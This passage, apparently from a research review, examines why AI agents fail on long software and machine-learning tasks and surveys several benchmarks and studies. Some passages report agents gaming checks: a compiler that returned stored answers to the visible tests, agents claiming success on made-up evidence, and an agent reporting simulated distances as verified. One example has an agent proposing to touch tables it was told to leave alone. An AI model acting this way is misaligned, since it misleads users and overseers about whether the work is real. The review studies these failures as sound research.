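- If the model reviews its own work and tries again, it still decides whether to retry and when to stop.
- A separate planning stage can produce a bad plan, which the agent then follows faithfully.
- A written record of the task's state is only as good as what the model chooses to write in it.

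This argument is strong for loops, required checks and stopping rules, but weaker for the rest of the work. A loop can guarantee that the model writes eight summaries, but some of them may be wrong, and those errors accumulate too. Someone who expects better models to fix these failures could also reply that nobody needs a guarantee. A model that chose the wrong next step once in a million times would spoil about one in a thousand jobs of a thousand steps.

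The context may also grow more than Qi and colleagues suggest. They say its length depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on the number of steps. But a parent call keeps a summary of each finished child, so a loop of 1,000 experiments would collect 1,000 summaries unless the programmer trimmed them. A one-line summary can also leave out the reason for a choice, as a condensed OpenHands history can.

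AIDE already follows part of this advice. Its outer loop kept the model working on MLE-bench, but the model still wrote the scoring code, sometimes incorrectly. A program protects only the steps that its developers build into it. Qi and colleagues concede that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with the model in charge. Machine learning projects include both structured and exploratory work, because developers can specify the data split and the scoring in advance but can't know which ideas will be worth trying later.

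Their own evidence comes mainly from an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps on three parts of the OSWorld benchmark. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The difference is large, but 15-step tasks are a poor substitute for a long software project. The comparison is also between whole systems, so something other than workflow control may have helped.

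Wang and colleagues argue more moderately in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* that "scaling base models alone is insufficient". They built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled steps, and found that planning errors and forgetting became more prominent as tasks grew. They reason that a longer task offers many more ways to divide up the work, and a bad division early affects everything after it and is hard to undo. Limited memory also forces a trade-off between remembering old constraints and taking in new observations.

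Their remedy leaves the model in charge but has the scaffold check and repair the plan during the run and bring old constraints back to the model's attention. Storing the constraints isn't enough, because an agent can ignore one that is still in its context. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, and the agent later proposes deleting an index on them even though the instruction is still in its context. Qi and colleagues would object that the same unreliable model is still directing the work.

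Wang and colleagues also think that small errors compound, so they accept part of the first explanation. But their case against relying on better models is incomplete, because an agent that fails at planning might need either a new scaffold or a model that plans better.

A researcher can test this explanation by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. If agents fail just as often when ordinary code handles the loop, the checks and the stopping rule, then control of the workflow was not the problem. New models could also undermine the explanation by finishing thousand-step projects almost every time in a plain loop with a growing history. Qi and colleagues would still be right that nothing guaranteed success, but the lack of a guarantee would matter to few users.

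### Whatever goes unchecked decays

Many programs can pass the same tests, but only some are easy to extend. If developers train and judge agents by whether the tests pass, nothing steers the agents towards those programs. Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench around this problem. They argue that pass rates can stay stable while the code gets harder to work with, which most benchmarks don't reveal. Adding one more branch to a large function does little harm by itself, but the harm builds up when the agent does the same at each new specification.

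Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that agents now write more code than anyone can review, so automated tests become the only oversight. This invites reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a full specification and visible tests that try each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the features in ways the specification requires, and the researchers measure how far the pass rate drops from the visible tests to the hidden ones.

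One agent, for instance, had to build a database. It wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and passed all the visible tests. But these pieces could not share information about columns, so a query that joined two tables and then grouped the result would fail. The database passed only 35% of the hidden tests.

This could explain why longer projects go worse. Ten features form 45 pairs, and forty features form 780. If the developer writes a few tests for each feature, the number of tests grows fourfold while the number of pairs grows about seventeenfold. Zhao and colleagues found larger drops on larger programs, although size only roughly predicted the drop.

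Outright cheating was rare, but one case shows how a search can reward it. AIDE was directing OpenAI's Codex agent in building a C compiler. An early attempt was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the fake compiler because it had the higher visible score.

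Still, incomplete checks may not explain the whole drop. The hidden tests are harder than the visible ones, so an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would show much the same drop. Zhao and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by adding combined tests to the visible set. On the database task, the drop shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked feedback. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Stronger models also had smaller drops, as one would expect if ability were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues accept this but point out that even the strongest models had a drop.

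SlopCodeBench raises a different difficulty because its agents never see the tests, so they can't be shaping their code to pass them. If incomplete checks caused the code to decay, they must have acted earlier, for example through training that rewarded passing tests and ignored design. Orlanski and colleagues document the decay but do not test its cause. They also found that asking for clean code improved the first version but did not slow the later decline, so the lack of such a request does not fully explain the decay.

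A wider pattern fits this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued rapid progress on tasks that a program can check and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is easier to apply when a program can check the results. But the models may also have failed simply because designing a useful evaluation is harder than writing code.

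Evidence that incomplete checks are not to blame would include code that became steadily easier to extend even though nobody trained or judged the models on that quality. It would also include code that kept decaying after developers started to reward a good measure of how easy it is to extend. In the second case, a defender of the explanation could always say that the new measure was incomplete too, so researchers would have to agree beforehand on which hidden tests count as a fair measure of the goal.

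### Some of the failure is in the measurement

When earlier machine learning agents searched for a long time, their results on test data sometimes peaked and then got worse. Researchers called this overfitting, meaning the agents had tuned their solutions to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues blame unreliable scores instead in *AIRA2* (2026). In older systems such as AIDE, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so the search tended to pick scripts with an easy split or a scoring bug.

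Luck alone can raise the best reported score. Suppose every script in the hospital project has a true score of 0.74, and the choice of split moves the reported score up or down at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 10 scripts will then report about 0.755 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.765, even though all the scripts are equally good. If the scripts do differ in quality, a weaker one may score higher than a better one by luck. Bugs can do more damage than luck, because once a faulty script reports a perfect score, no correct script can beat it.

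Hambardzumyan and colleagues propose fixing the data split once, hiding the validation answers from the agent, and having a separate program compute every score. They also reserve some data for choosing the final solution. With these changes, longer searches no longer made the results worse. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noise rather than memorisation, but expect true overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

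They blame measurement for only some of the failures. They also describe agents that game the scores they report, a problem of incomplete checks, and fixed prompts that are too rigid for complicated debugging, a problem with the scaffold.

Some of these failures are real. If noise leads an agent to submit a weak program, the user still gets that program. Failures on broken benchmark tasks, like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, are different because the agent may have done nothing wrong.

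The measured length of a task can depend on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. A job that takes a maintainer ten minutes could take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

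Better measurement would directly test this explanation. If solutions still got worse on test data during a long search with a fixed, hidden split and correct scoring, noise could not be the main cause. For software tasks, the equivalent is to repair the broken tests and count the failures that remain. This explanation cannot account for some failures. In the hospital agent's trajectory, for example, step 40 contradicts step 3, whatever the scores were.

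### One mistake, four explanations

All four explanations can be true of the same run. A more reliable model might not have changed the hospital project's split, and a different scaffold would have blocked the change. A check that no patient appeared in both sets would have caught it, and an outside program with a fixed split would not have reported 0.83. Any one of these would probably have saved the project, so finding that one works doesn't prove that its absence was the only cause.

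The sharpest disagreement is between Sinha and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, who start from the same arithmetic but give opposite advice. They differ on whether better models will still make enough errors to matter on tasks of the length people care about. That depends on how fast errors become rarer and how fast people give agents longer tasks.

By contrast, Zhao and colleagues and Hambardzumyan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both study solutions that look better during the run than they turn out to be. But the visible tests in SpecBench stay the same for every attempt, so lucky splits can't explain the drop there. Machine learning agents that choose their own splits face both problems, and a fixed split removes only the problem of lucky splits.

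The table shows what each explanation implies. The researchers do not address every question in it, so some entries, especially in the row on transfer, extend their arguments.

| Question | Small errors accumulate | The scaffold gives the model the wrong job | Whatever goes unchecked decays | Some of the failure is in the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does length itself do harm? | Mainly by adding chances to slip | Yes, because the history grows and the model has more steps to direct | Yes, because untested combinations of features multiply | Less than it seems, if tests are broken or task lengths are wrong |
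| Is lost information a major cause? | No, agents slip even with the full plan in view | Yes, along with information that is present but ignored | Only where no check would expose the loss | No clear prediction |
| Why is the code hard to build on? | The model makes design errors, which should become rarer | The model loses sight of the overall design | Passing tests doesn't require good structure | Measures of code quality may misjudge some code |
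| Why do validation scores exceed test scores? | The agent makes mistakes in splitting or scoring | The model controls scoring that a program should handle | The search favours anything that raises the visible score | Scores are noisy, and the search picks lucky ones |
| What should transfer? | A more reliable model should do better on most tasks | A good workflow should suit new models, but only tasks with a similar structure | Skill should transfer poorly to work that is hard to check | Results should agree better once the scoring is consistent |
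| Will the failures fade as models improve? | Yes | They will become rarer, but long tasks will stay unreliable without better scaffolds | Mostly where developers check for them | Not the part caused by faulty scoring, until someone fixes it |

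## Do long runs fail more often than accumulated small errors predict?

Long jobs would fail more often than short ones even if later steps were no harder than earlier ones, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Nobody appears to have fully tested, on a real software project, whether agents fail more often than this alone would predict. Partial evidence suggests that later steps get harder, mainly because agents build on their own uncorrected mistakes.

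### The baseline

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and every further step multiplies the result by p again, so

P(success over n steps) = pⁿ

Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the length of job that the agent finishes that often:

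n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length finished half the time | Length finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The formula underestimates how long an agent can run if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that slips on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine slips in ten, makes a lasting mistake on only 0.1% of steps. It can therefore complete 693 steps without a lasting mistake about half the time, compared with 69 steps if it repaired none of its slips.

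The formula is too optimistic if earlier work makes later steps harder. Suppose the agent's reliability starts at 99% and falls by 0.01 percentage points per step, reaching just above 98% at step 100. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is then 22%, compared with 37% if reliability stayed at 99%. In the hospital project, the agent split the table by row at step 40, so every later comparison used misleading scores and even careful work could lead to a bad choice.

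Dependence between steps can also help the agent. If it finds some tasks easy and others hard, its correct steps cluster in the easy tasks. It then finishes more long tasks than its average reliability would predict, which makes the baseline harder to test.

### Why a success curve is not enough

One test is to plot success rate against task length and check the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits METR's data well. An agent's success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

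Later analyses with more flexible curves found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on, and Ord dropped the constant-rate model. A result from Kwa and colleagues at METR also suggests a falling rate. They found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, whereas a constant rate implies a factor of about 3.1.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the failure rate can fall over the course of a run even if agents don't become more reliable, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have a constant reliability of 99.9% per step on half the tasks and 97% on the other half. About 42% of runs fail in the first 50 steps, but only 19% of the survivors fail in the next 50, because most of the runs on hard tasks have already ended. Repeated runs of the same task can separate this effect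 from a real change during the run, but one set of different tasks can't.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell geometrically with length across 10,664 runs, as the formula pⁿ predicts. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. Success fell fastest in a cipher task, where one early wrong edit made every later step wrong, which matches the formula's assumption that agents don't recover from errors. But a constant error rate in long runs may still be higher than the error rate on the same steps done separately. Comparing the two rates would show whether length does harm.

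### A controlled test with running sums

Sinha and colleagues made the steps in their running-total task as simple and uniform as they could. Each turn gave the model a common five-letter word, which stood for a whole number between −99 and 99 in a dictionary it could see. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was already wrong. This let them measure reliability at turn 100 without counting an error carried over from turn 5.

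All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have kept about a 50% chance until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the baseline, which assumes a constant error rate, underestimated how often long runs would fail on this task.

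To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the longer context did some harm, though almost none in the largest models. Adding wrong answers to the history made all the models, including the largest, do even worse at turn 100. Because only the errors in the history changed, the experiment is good evidence that self-conditioning causes mistakes.

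The remedies had mixed results. Rechecking the total at every turn helped one model family at first, but it filled the context sooner, and performance then collapsed. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only a little. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this task suits that remedy unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Other tasks depend on earlier turns, and in the hospital example the same remedy would have deleted the agent's reason for splitting by patient.

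Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the text, and these models also work through each turn without rereading their earlier reasoning. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, it made about one mistake per 9,800 additions.

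These were the models of 2025, and most agents now use reasoning models, so this narrow form of self-conditioning probably explains few current failures. A broader form may persist, in which an agent repeats or builds on its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% looked like this, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. In software, mistakes can also persist in the code, so even a model that ignores its earlier errors in the conversation still has to work with the code they left behind.

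### Comparing a long task with its own parts

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to run the test on realistic work. A researcher first divides a long task into stages that can each be checked, such as changing the data model and then updating the interface. The agent attempts every stage separately, starting from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete. If q₁, q₂ and so on are its success rates, the prediction for the whole task is

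P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The researcher then runs the same agent, with the same tools and budget, on the whole task from start to finish. The horizon residual compares the two results:

residual = ln( P(expected) / P(observed) )

In their hypothetical example, an agent makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean that accumulated small errors fully account for the failure rate, and a negative one would suggest that the agent recovers from errors or learns something useful during the run.

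This is a better baseline than pⁿ because it allows stages to differ in difficulty, but it depends on the quality of the checkpoints. A checkpoint may reveal how to divide up the job, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. It may also build on a different solution to the previous stage than the agent would have chosen. A positive residual also doesn't identify the cause, since the damage may come from the conversation, the code, or a bad plan. Peng and colleagues don't measure residuals themselves, but they compared nine earlier studies with their protocol and found that none carried out all of it.

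For HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer by inserting steps, such as an extra permission check before changing a file, or by joining tasks, such as asking a robot to stack some cubes and then line up a sphere.

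Success stayed fairly steady over the first few extensions and then dropped sharply, at a different point in each domain, whereas pⁿ falls most at the start. But the added steps may have been harder, and the study does not include a prediction made by multiplying the success rates on the separate parts. An agent that completed single web tasks 60% of the time would complete three in a row only 22% of the time, even if long tasks posed no special difficulty.

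The study's labels for the causes of failure are fairly reliable, since a language model and a human agreed well on 40 trajectories. However, the study mainly breaks failures down by domain rather than task length, which gives little direct support for the reported shift towards planning errors and forgetting as tasks get longer. None of the four domains is a software project, so the result may not carry over to software projects.

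*ChainSWE* (Peng et al., 2026) comes closer for software. Agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. In one mode, the experimenters install the correct fixes for all earlier bugs before each new one. In another, the agent has to continue from its own code. Across 304 bugs in 100 series, agents fixed 58.9% when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own.

Compounding can't produce this drop, because the average success per bug should stay the same if the bugs are independent, even though the chance of fixing all the bugs in a series falls. Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs in their own code. When they started from correct code, they could fix 318 of these but not the rest, so inherited code accounts for up to about half of the failures.

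### When an agent inherits its own mistakes

The most detailed evidence on recent agents comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*. They had ten agents build 73 software features, each in two to ten stages reconstructed from the history of an open-source project. The agents included ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents did not see the results. Each agent kept the same conversation throughout and began each new stage from its existing code, whether or not that code had passed.

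Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of features worked at the end. Accumulated small errors could explain the whole decline. If every stage had an independent 62.7% chance of passing, agents would complete 39% of two-stage features, 15% of four-stage ones, and about 22% over the benchmark's mix of lengths, which is slightly below the actual rate. They did worse than predicted on features with five or more stages, where 2 of about 130 runs succeeded and the same calculation predicts about 8. But there were only about 13 such features, and they may simply have been hard.

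The dependence between neighbouring stages is much more striking. The agent's next addition passed its tests 70.2% of the time after a passed stage, compared with 22.6% after a failed one.

A simple model with two states, passed and failed, shows what this does over a long project. If x is the share of runs that pass the current stage, the share that pass the next is

0.702x + 0.226(1 − x)

Starting from 62.7%, this gives shares of 52%, then 48%, then 45%. The share levels off at 0.226 / (0.226 + 0.298), or about 43%. If a failure had no effect on the next stage, the share would stay near 70%.

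The model probably overestimates agents' success because it uses only the latest stage. In the real runs, after an agent failed a stage, it failed 85% of the remaining stages on average. Passing a later stage also doesn't mean that the agent has fixed the earlier failure. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a feature that passed the final tests.

### Could the tasks just be harder?

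The gap between 70.2% and 22.6% does not by itself show that failures cause more failures. Suppose nothing carries over from stage to stage, but agents pass each stage 77% of the time in half of the runs and 9% of the time in the other half, because some features are much harder for them than others. A run that passed one stage would then probably be an easy one, so the next stage would pass 70% of the time after a pass and 23% after a failure, which matches the observed figures.

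Wang, Wu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing agents on the same stage of the same feature, in 109 cases where some had passed the previous stage and others had failed it. Agents that had passed the previous stage succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it. The gap shrank only from 47.6 percentage points to 43.6, so differences in difficulty between features explain little of it.

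Differences between agents could explain more of the gap, because stronger agents are more likely to pass both stages. But the gap also appears within every agent's results, so overall strength can't explain all of it. Neither comparison holds both the agent and the feature fixed, so neither rules out that an agent is unusually bad at a particular feature, for instance because it misunderstands the same requirement at every stage.

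The trajectories link failures to specific faults. Three language models labelled the cause of each failed stage after the first. By majority vote, they attributed the failure at least partly to a fault from an earlier stage in 72.9% of cases, and entirely in 47.1%. A researcher who labelled 90 stages without seeing these answers agreed with the majority label every time. This makes a purely statistical explanation much less plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence, because nobody repaired the earlier faults and reran the stages to see whether they would pass.

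By comparison, length seemed to matter little. Among runs in which every earlier stage had passed, the success rate at later stages was between 67% and 78%, with no downward trend. However, runs without a failure are more likely to involve easy features and strong agents, which could hide a gradual decline. Stages in which the scaffold condensed the conversation did about five or six points worse than similar stages without condensing, a small difference compared with the 47.6-point gap.

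Agents rarely recovered from an error because they rarely noticed it. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, they missed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they can often repair an error once they find it. But they did so in only about 3.5% of the stages that needed a repair, so the baseline's assumption that nobody corrects a mistake is nearly right for these agents.

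The agents' own tests gave them little help. After a failed stage, agents often finished the next one with all of their own tests passing, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually blamed something unrelated or a problem that was already there. Agents gave this explanation in 321 stages, but ran the same test on the earlier code to check it in only 23 of them. In the hospital project, an agent might see a test for shared patients fail and assume that the test was out of date.

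### How faults spread through a codebase

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed individual faults through longer projects. It tested agents on 98 milestones (groups of related changes) from seven open-source projects, with 9 to 23 milestones in each. The score for a milestone combines how much of the new behaviour works with how much old behaviour the agent has broken. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's correct code. When they built on their own earlier code instead, the best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands.

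As with ChainSWE, these are averages per milestone, so independent errors wouldn't lower them. The isolated score is high partly because the annotators tried out each milestone separately with a strong agent and clarified the instructions where it failed. But the later milestones don't seem much harder in themselves. When agents did the milestones in isolation, their total score kept rising at a nearly steady rate, whereas when they built on their own code it levelled off.

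Deng and colleagues traced every test that passed and later failed for the Claude Opus 4.6 agent in Claude Code, recording where the fault began, which later milestones inherited it, and whether the agent ever repaired it. They also counted tests that could no longer run, for instance because the code they needed would not build. As projects went on, a growing share of the problems were inherited failures and missing tests rather than new faults. About 57% of the recorded events traced back to logic errors, where the agent tried to change the right thing but got it wrong. The others came from missing pieces or unnecessary changes. Another language model assigned these causes, so the percentage is approximate.

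The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but the damage to old ones accumulated. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write the code for each new task and failed mainly at keeping the rest of the system working.

That seems to conflict with FeatureArc, where only 3.3% of runs with a working new feature had broken existing behaviour. Part of the difference is that the 3.3% excludes runs in which the new feature was itself faulty. Across all runs, the figure is 11.1%. SWE-Milestone also has longer projects, with an average of about 6,200 tests of old behaviour per milestone, and uses older models. In both studies, most later problems came from faults that agents had introduced earlier and not fixed. The studies differ on whether the typical fault is a broken old feature or a new one that never worked.

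### What would settle the question

The first step would be to run Peng and colleagues' comparison on a set of software projects. This would take many runs, especially if the agent rarely finishes. In their four-repair example, 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task would put the shortfall between a factor of about 1.7 and 10. Most of that uncertainty comes from the whole-task runs, because only about five would succeed. Researchers would also have to repeat the same tasks to avoid mistaking a mixture of easy and hard projects for a change during the run.

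If agents still did worse than predicted, the next step would be to separate the code from the conversation. The same agent would attempt the same late stage under four conditions:

| | New conversation | The agent's own earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Measures the difficulty of the stage itself | Adds any harm from the history in its context |
| The agent's own code | Adds any harm from inherited faults | The ordinary long run |

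ChainSWE covers three of these conditions, since it also has a mode in which the agent keeps both its own code and the record of its work on the previous bug. It doesn't test correct code with the agent's own conversation. That condition is awkward to set up because the conversation would describe code that is no longer there, which could itself confuse the agent. A partial solution is to repair only the known fault and tell the agent about the change.

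If correct code restored most of the lost performance, developers would gain most from running independent tests between stages, so that agents stopped building on faults they hadn't noticed. If a new conversation restored it, developers could get much the same benefit by restarting the agent at each stage with good notes.

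## Is the needed information missing, or present and unused?

Good notes only help an agent that failed because it no longer had the information in them. When the hospital agent split the table by row at step 40, it contradicted its decision from step 3. That decision might have dropped out of the context, or it might still have been there in full when the model wrote the script. In a different run, the agent might never have checked whether patients appeared in several rows, so it would not have made the decision at all.

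Each case needs a different remedy. Better notes or a longer context would help if the agent has lost information. If the agent has the information but doesn't use it, it needs a reminder or an independent check at the moment it acts. If it has made an assumption without checking, it needs to run one more command, such as one that counts the rows per patient before it splits the table.

In runs of a few dozen steps, agents seem to fail far more often because of unchecked assumptions and unused evidence than because of lost information. In longer runs, they lose information after the scaffold has condensed the history, and what they lose is mostly rules about how they should work.

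### Failed terminal runs, step by step

The most detailed evidence comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 of them failures, on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The runs used three scaffolds, including OpenHands, and seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run. Two annotators, who agreed closely, then read the whole run and settled the final labels.

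In each failed run, they marked three steps:

- the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure
- lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, if there was one

The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Agents therefore often kept working for several steps after the run could no longer recover, with no visible sign that it had failed.

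The medians overstate how long agents had to recover. Lock-in typically came one step after the decisive error, and in 39% of failed runs it came at the same step. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Whether a run was "recoverable" is also judged in hindsight. Lock-in means that the agent did not recover afterwards, which doesn't prove that it couldn't have.

The three steps can be far apart. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks.

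1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The `cd` failed without printing anything. The agent took the silence for success, and this was the decisive error.
2. At step 6, it tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output, and began building the site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in here.
3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site without a single error.
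4. At step 23, it asked Git to record the files, and Git replied that the folder was not a repository.

Nothing had dropped out of the agent's context in this run, and at step 2 it had noted which folder it was starting from. But it had no sign that the `cd` had not moved it. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3 would have shown that it was still in the starting folder. Even at step 23 the agent could in principle have moved the pages into the repository, so lock-in is better understood as a description of what agents did than as a limit on what they could do.

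### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. The last column of the table shows roughly how their categories correspond to the three possibilities in the hospital project.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7% | Never checked, or present and unused |
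| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% | Lost, or present and unused |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% | Present and misread |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Present and unused |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% | Never checked |
| Lacking the required knowledge | 24.0% | None |
| Choosing a reasonable approach but carrying it out wrongly | 8.8% | None |
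| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% | None |
| Other | 0.6% | None |

The first five causes make up 57.9% of the failures, apart from rounding. Zhao and colleagues describe them as misuse of available information, but that includes both requirements the model could read in the prompt and facts the agent would have had to check, such as that the `cd` had failed. The 57.9% therefore doesn't mean that most failed agents already had the information they needed.

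Going by the table, lost information could explain at most the 14.9% of failures in which the agent neglected a requirement, unless some of the false premises also came from forgotten facts. The share may be smaller, because that label also covers cases where the agent ignored a requirement that was still in the context.

False premises are hard to classify because some of them contradict evidence the agent has already seen. In another run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder. It tried `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and learned that it was not installed. The agent then ran a command to create the folder, joined to a second command that used `sudo` to add a group of users and would start only if the first succeeded. The only error came from `sudo`, so the first command must have worked. The agent still concluded that it lacked permission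 to create the folder and built one somewhere else.

Zhao and colleagues rightly call this a false premise, but the evidence against it was in the latest output, so a larger memory would not have helped. The agent needed to work out what the output implied or list the folder's contents.

The pattern held across scaffolds and models. The five causes together accounted for 44% to 80% of failures in each of the 21 combinations. The share was lowest for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands and highest for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2, a scaffold built for terminal work.

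### How agents responded to warnings

Successful agents made mistakes too. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were also about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. What differed was the response: agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of failed ones. (These shares must refer to runs that had a signal, since 92% is more than 74%.)

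This contrast probably exaggerates how much responding helps. A successful agent had the whole run to respond, but a failed agent had only until lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after that. Easier tasks may also produce clearer error messages. A fairer test would give agents the same warning at the same step and make only some of them stop to deal with it.

An agent can respond to a problem and still fail because it misunderstands it. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent its remaining steps mainly on repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point used made-up evidence to claim success, usually at or after lock-in.

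Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a separate model could catch the failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judged whether it had already passed lock-in. It caught 18.2% of the locked-in runs when it knew only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. For failures caused by a neglected requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%, but the monitor still missed nearly four in five of these failures even when it had been given the requirement.

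The runs were too short to show much about memory over long projects. The median failed run had 27 steps, and OpenHands by default doesn't start condensing its history until around step 60. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which may have included some of the longest. Lost information could therefore be common in a project of a thousand steps even if it is rare in this sample.

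### Evidence in the record that nobody used

Wang and colleagues looked for unused evidence more directly in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the November 2026 study that describes the agent with the renamed chat account. They examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run ended. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

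In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but didn't act on it. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, and those runs still failed.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so they ended up in the same loop through different actions.

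A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, with one instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators check a sample, so their percentages are less secure than those of Zhao and colleagues. They compared the origin Claude gave for each mistake with the decisive step that people had marked in 88 of the runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. This gives some support for the locations, but doesn't test whether Claude correctly identified the evidence that contradicted a mistake.

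Knowing that a run failed, and what the right answer was, also makes a reader more likely to see an ambiguous web page as contrary evidence. The study has no successful runs for comparison, so it can't rule out that agents ignore just as much contrary evidence when they succeed. Most of the tasks were research questions that the agents answered with web searches and short programs, which is quite different from extending a large codebase. For software, the study mainly adds a plausible mechanism to the evidence from Terminal-Bench.

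### Late steps can hide the cause

If decisive errors come early and symptoms come late, anyone who reads only the end of a run is likely to blame the wrong thing. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested how well automated tools find the earliest decisive error. They collected 102 failed runs on real software repositories, including 30 by OpenHands, with an average of about 52 steps. Two people marked the earliest step in each run whose correction would have led to success, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

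They then tested some of these labels by intervening, which few studies of failure do. In 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators corrected the marked step, left everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded.

This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though it doesn't show that each was the only cause. The annotators wrote the corrections themselves, so they may have passed on some of their own understanding of the problem to the agents. Restarting the agents from the same points without a correction would have been a useful control, because some might have succeeded on a second try. Wang, Xie and Huo also kept only runs with exactly one failing test, which favours failures with a single clear cause.

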